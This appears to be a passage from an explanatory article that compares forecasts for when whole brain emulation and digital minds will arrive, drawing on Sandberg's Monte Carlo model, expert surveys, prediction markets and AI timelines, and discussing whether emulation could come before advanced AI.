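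Shiller estimates demand by adding up forecasts for possible products, including virtual friends, tutors, robot assistants, AI researchers and game characters. For each product, he estimates when a usable version will appear, how many potential customers it has and how quickly they will adopt it. Products that provide companionship or personal help account for most of the median, because each person might want one. His mean for 2050 is much higher, at 12 billion, because he allows a small chance that companies will run enormous numbers of AI workers or simulated people. Many of these minds would be inactive most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for six hours a week, so if there were a billion of them, only about 36 million would be running at any moment.

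Uploads appear in this list only as one kind of "avatar", a system that stands in for someone who has died. An avatar could also be a chatbot trained on the dead person's messages. Shiller considers avatars a niche product, and his median projection for them is zero even in 2050.

His second method estimates supply:

digital minds = world AI computing power × share used for digital minds ÷ computing power per mind

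In his "moderate" scenario, growth in chip production and efficiency gradually levels off, and the world has 3.25×10^25 FLOP/s by 2050. Shiller thinks the share used for digital minds will most likely be between 0.001% and 0.1%. At 0.01%, the number of minds depends almost entirely on what counts as one:

| What counts as one mind | Computing power per mind | Minds in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A small language model (Llama-2 7B) producing 100 tokens per second | 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s | 2.3 billion |
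| AI that matches a human brain's abilities, by Carlsmith's estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.3 million |
| An emulation that occupies 20,000 H100s | 4×10^19 FLOP/s | About 80 |

The last row isn't Shiller's, but it uses his figure of 2×10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 and assumes that future chips have the same ratio of memory to speed. On that assumption, the computing power that could run over two billion small chatbots could run fewer than a hundred emulations. Shiller concludes that people's interest in digital minds, and their comfort with them, will probably limit the population more than computing power will. That is plausible for virtual friends that can run on a fraction of a chip, but an emulation that occupies a data centre would be too expensive for almost anyone who wanted one.

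## When emulation is expected, and whether advanced AI comes first

Forecasts for the first emulation of a human brain range from 2028 to the next century, with most central estimates between the late 2040s and the 2070s. Forecasts for advanced AI also vary widely but are mostly earlier. The dates are hard to compare because forecasters set different thresholds and some assume that the technology will eventually arrive.

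### Sandberg's simulation of 100,000 futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation needs three things: affordable computers that are fast enough, a way to scan a whole brain in enough detail, and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Emulation becomes possible when the last of them arrives:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

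Since nobody knows these dates, Sandberg had a program draw them at random 100,000 times. Each run worked like this:

1. The program picks how detailed the emulation must be. The average is near level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, which models voltages and currents within each neuron, and the choice typically varies by one level.
2. It picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data on computing power per dollar. The hardware arrives when the budget can buy enough of it.
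4. It picks a year in the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Scanning succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten.
5. Neuroscience starts in the same year, but the time it takes varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

In the runs where computers became powerful enough, the median arrival date for emulation was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. In the other 20% of runs, computers never became powerful enough, so the chance of emulation by 2064 across all runs was about 40%. Every run assumes that emulating a brain is possible in principle.

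The result depends heavily on how computing improves. With older data, the median was 2059, but 51% of runs never produced an emulation. With steady exponential growth instead of an S-shaped curve, the median was 2115. The second change moves the median by 51 years, so it is hard to accept Sandberg's view that such changes made no drastic difference to his conclusions. He also said the model mostly combines his own guesses.

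Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Cheaper chips, neuromorphic or not, would bring emulation forward only if hardware is the last requirement met, which now looks less likely than it did in 2014. djbinder estimates that renting the GPUs for one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour if five compartments per neuron are enough. Sandberg's largest budget would already cover nearly three years at that rate, but nobody has the scan or the neuroscience that the emulation would also need.

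Twelve of the 30 years that Sandberg allowed for serious scanning to start have passed, and no industrial effort to scan a human brain has begun. If scanning is equally likely to start in any remaining year, the average starting date moves from 2029 to about 2035. Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation needs, and that slow progress on any of the others could delay emulation. Sandberg's model, for example, represents image analysis, laboratory experiments and validation with a single random number.

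### Later forecasts

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered whether emulation would arrive by 2063. They were least certain whether anyone would develop tiny probes to collect data inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these uncertainties and thought the most likely was that people would achieve emulation and use it fairly cooperatively.

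Daniel Eth has since become much more pessimistic. In a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, he gave emulation a 3% chance of arriving before any other human-level AI. He thinks neurons probably affect one another through many "side channels", because there was no evolutionary pressure for them to have tidy inputs and outputs. For emulation to come first, researchers would have to find and test all of these channels before anyone used the same knowledge to build brain-inspired AI.

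In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether a concerted effort could produce emulations soon enough to help with AI safety. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), this could work only if human-level AI was not extremely close, extra effort could speed up emulation significantly, and doing so did not create other serious risks. Barry Bentley told the workshop that in worms, only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity are connected by a synapse. Some of the other correlations must come from chains of neurons or shared inputs, but the finding fits Eth's worry about side channels.

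The boldest forecast at the workshop came from Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company. He argued that uploading a human brain could be possible within five years, by May 2028, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. His forecast will almost certainly fail, because with 17 months left, nobody has scanned even a whole mouse brain in that detail, and the microscopes alone for a one-year human scan would cost billions of dollars.

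Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a generic human one by the late 2040s. He calls this timeline optimistic, and the later dates depend on success with the small brains. He says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay human emulation until the end of the century. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also described human emulation as probably a few decades away, but this is not an independent forecast because the institute was presenting the report that Schons led.

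Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect a longer wait. In October 2025, the estimate in *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, based on 173 forecasters. Another copy of the forecast on Metaculus gives March 2073, with a range from December 2041 to 2204. Such a wide range is reasonable because nobody has yet demonstrated the technology, even in a worm.

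### What 67 experts expect of digital minds

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people when the first digital mind of any kind, not only an emulation, would exist. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. A system counted only if its capacity for welfare, meaning how much events could benefit or harm it, was at least roughly that of a human, so an emulated fly would not count even if it were conscious.

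The median participant gave a 73% chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind. The median chance that one would exist by the end of 2025 was only 4.5%, but it rose to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040. Participants thought it as likely as not by mid-century, and gave 65% for 2100. Some participants lowered their estimates to allow for a catastrophe that would end such work.

The median estimates for 2040 were about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the academics and 15% among the professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion, but they have the most practice at predicting. The sample probably leaned towards people who take digital minds seriously, though this may not have affected the overall median much. Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public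 both gave conscious AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050.

Participants also judged which kinds of system could be conscious and which would be first. The table gives their median answers, which need not add up to 100%:

| System | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
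| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind, ever | – | 20% |

Brain simulations ranked first in principle but far behind machine learning in practice, because companies are already building machine learning systems on a huge scale. The 10% for neuromorphic systems also covers quantum computers and anything else participants could imagine, so the chance for neuromorphic systems alone must be lower. One reason participants gave was that people still know very little about how to build neuromorphic systems.

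For questions about growth, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040. The median participant expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of 1,000 humans within a year, a million within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. A minority expected much slower growth, so the mean time to reach a billion was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

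The main argument for rapid growth is that whoever trains the first digital mind will already have enough chips to run many copies. One participant calculated that a trillion minds, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would need 10^27 FLOP/s. An emulation needs far more hardware than this estimate assumes, mainly for memory, so these growth forecasts shouldn't be applied to uploads. The survey also includes a comment that brain simulations and neuromorphic systems may face more barriers to spreading than machine learning does.

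### How far AI has come

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that people still decide what needs doing, and that the 3.1 workdays in OpenAI's figures measure how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

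Two other sources give forecasts for higher thresholds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents an April and May 2026 poll that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises a model of when AI will take over programming.

| Threshold | Status or forecast | Source |
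|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of up to a few days, under human direction | Reached in September 2026 | Engadget |
| 80% success on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target is March 2028 | Engadget |
| Coding AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers | Still ahead in mid-2026 | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
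| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts), if it happens this century | Forecasting Research Institute |

AI has therefore begun to do research work, while emulation researchers haven't completed the first step on Schons's list. Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain, or even a fly's.

In the last row of the table, Schons's date for human emulation and the poll's date for AI both fall in the late 2040s, but his date is optimistic, while the poll's is a median. Sandberg's model allows a fairer comparison because, like the poll, it separates whether something happens from when. The median superforecaster gave the AI threshold an 80% chance of being met, with 2047 as the median date if it is, so the chance by 2047 is roughly 40%. Sandberg's model reaches 40% for emulation in 2064, 17 years later.

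The AI threshold is also much harder to meet. Nobody would expect an emulation of a brilliant lawyer to outperform most chemists, let alone most professionals in every other occupation. AI that only matched one capable person at most mental work would arrive earlier than AI that met the poll's definition.

AI forecasts have recently moved earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks published predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Everyone in it who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date, while only one person did so in 2025. A group that changes direction this quickly can't know the date precisely, but a shift of a few years either way wouldn't close the gap between the AGI and emulation forecasts.

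### Forecasts of which comes first

The Metaculus question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* resolves yes if someone creates a lasting, sane emulation of a human before any other digital system equals or surpasses people in most or all core cognitive abilities. In October 2025, 434 forecasters gave this a 1.3% chance, slightly below the 1.5% in an older copy of the question. If neither technology exists by 2060, the question has no answer, so the forecast leaves out the futures with the slowest AI progress, where emulation would have its best chance.

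Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median chance of 27.5% that digital minds would come before AGI, defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. This is far above 1.3% because a conscious language model would count as a digital mind, so it is not evidence that uploads have a one in four chance of coming first.

Developing emulation first would not be enough to produce a large population of emulated people before advanced AI. Eth points out that Hanson's scenario also requires emulations to become cheaper than human workers, and the economy to have time to adjust, before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI. Some emulated people would presumably work on AI. If they ran faster than humans, as Hanson expects, they could shorten the period in which emulations had no competition.

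### A long pause in AI development

One of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that emulation would come before AGI only if countries agreed to stop developing AGI through machine learning. Such a pause would have to last more than 20 years to reach Schons's optimistic date and 38 years to reach Sandberg's median. If the pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 14% chance of lasting 38.

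The pause would also have to be selective. Emulation projects need AI to trace neurons and tens of thousands of advanced chips to run each emulation, so a treaty that limited large computing clusters could block emulation along with AI. If AI companies bought fewer chips, chip prices might also fall more slowly, which would delay affordable emulation. A ban that covered only conventional AI would leave neuromorphic AI as an obvious way around it.

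djbinder considers a pause that starts only after AGI exists, so that emulation can catch up with AI's help in about a year. If a pause had a constant risk of ending and an expected length of 12 months, it would have a 37% chance of outlasting a 12-month project. This is a much more realistic length of time, but the emulations would still come after AGI. djbinder gives only a 1% chance that the world agrees on such a pause and that emulations turn out to be useful for safety.

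### Spending on emulation at AI's scale

Emulation could attract far more money than it does now. Schons says only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on it, and the winning project at the 2023 workshop received $3,000. He estimates that emulation would cost about $100 million for small brains, $1 billion for a mouse brain and tens of billions for a human brain. Even if the human brain cost ten times that, the total would be comparable to the hundreds of billions of dollars that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says are now going into AI.

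djbinder agrees that spending on this scale would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doesn't expect it before AGI. Investors would need a reason to choose the slower technology. Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that emulation makes economic sense only if its total cost, including scanning, is no higher than the cost of AGI. Governments might pay for medical research or safety instead of profit, though they have never spent anything close to this amount on mapping brains.

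More money would buy more microscopes, but researchers would still have to learn from a fly before they could trust a mouse model, and from a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. On Sandberg's assumptions, a serious effort starting in 2027 would typically produce a working scanning method around 2037, and the neuroscience could take longer. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is 2028, nine years earlier.

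Research meant to make emulation arrive before advanced AI would probably also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems of emulation would be bad, because AI developers could use the partial results before anyone had a working emulation. djbinder estimated that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $100 billion would bring it forward by nearly three years. The effect would probably be smaller than that, because extra money tends to achieve less and less, but a discovery about how the brain learns could make it larger.

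### A stall in AI

AI could also stop improving without any agreement to pause it. Traders in the Manifold market put the chance of emulation by 2053 at 38% if there is still no other human-level AI by then. Eth calculated about 2.5%. He took his 1% chance that emulation arrives by 2053 and before other human-level AI, and divided it by the 40% chance that such AI has not arrived by that year. Sandberg's model gives about a 20% chance of emulation by 2053, with the runs where emulation never succeeds included in the total.

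The market is small and uses play money. Eth has studied the subject for longer than most traders, but his figure is only a personal judgement. Under any of these estimates, if a stall lasted until 2053, it is more likely than not that there would still be no emulation by then.

If AI progress stalled because companies ran out of good ideas, emulation could continue as before, although the companies would have more reason to look for ideas in neuroscience. If it stalled because chips stopped getting cheaper, emulation would suffer too. Neuromorphic hardware would be most valuable in that case, because it might keep improving when GPUs didn't. But Eth expects emulation to need more computing power than neuromorphic AI, since an emulation has to reproduce many details of how a brain works. If so, better neuromorphic chips would make neuromorphic AI affordable before emulation.

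### Emulation built with AI's help

The likeliest way to get emulations sooner than the forecasts suggest is for advanced AI to build them. Schons doubts that AI's gains in some steps will speed up the whole project much, because dozens of steps depend on one another. djbinder assumes a superintelligent AI that makes analysis and proofreading almost free, and estimates how long the remaining laboratory work would take:

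| Step | Time | Why AI can't skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2–4 months | Mistakes show up only when researchers compare the emulation with real behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

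The steps have to happen mostly in this order, so together they take between 7 and 20 months. djbinder thinks about six months is possible if simulations replace most experiments and everything works the first time, but that it could easily take more than a year. A cautious team might also want to emulate a monkey before a human.

The human scan would take a year with 16,000 microscopes, four months with 48,000, or two months with 96,000. At current prices, the microscopes would cost between $8 billion and $24 billion. Factories now make only a few hundred microscopes of this general type per year, so production would have to expand while the neuron and mouse experiments were still going on.

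The estimate leaves out the time needed to check whether an emulation stays the same person. Small errors in plasticity could take a year of experience to become obvious, which is about ten weeks at five times human speed. If the emulation failed this test, the researchers might have to start again from the neuron experiments. "Several years after AGI", which djbinder also calls possible, is therefore more plausible than one year.

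Metaculus forecasters are more doubtful still, putting the chance of human mind uploading within five years of AGI at 1% on a question by will_aldred (2024). The low estimate may partly reflect the legal and ethical obstacles to destroying someone's brain, and the difficulty of uploading a particular person rather than building a generic model. The first AGI might also be far less capable than the superintelligence djbinder assumes. Even so, 1% seems too low if AGI quickly leads to much more capable systems, because no step in djbinder's plan requires a discovery that is clearly beyond reach.

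Forecasters on Metaculus also predicted what would follow if people emulated a human brain. They expected an hour of an emulated person's experience to cost $7,620, just below djbinder's range of $8,000 to $40,000. They expected 93,700 people to be uploaded in the busiest five-year period, though their range ran from 649 to 17 million.

Copying could make the population much larger. When scanning or neuroscience arrived last in Sandberg's model, computers had often become so cheap that a million dollars would buy enough computing to run many emulations at once. In the most extreme quarter of those runs, it would buy enough for billions, although Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. If advanced AI solves scanning and neuroscience after decades of chip production for its own use, computing could be similarly cheap when the first emulation arrives. AI-assisted emulation therefore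 has a better chance of producing a large population quickly, but only after advanced AI exists.
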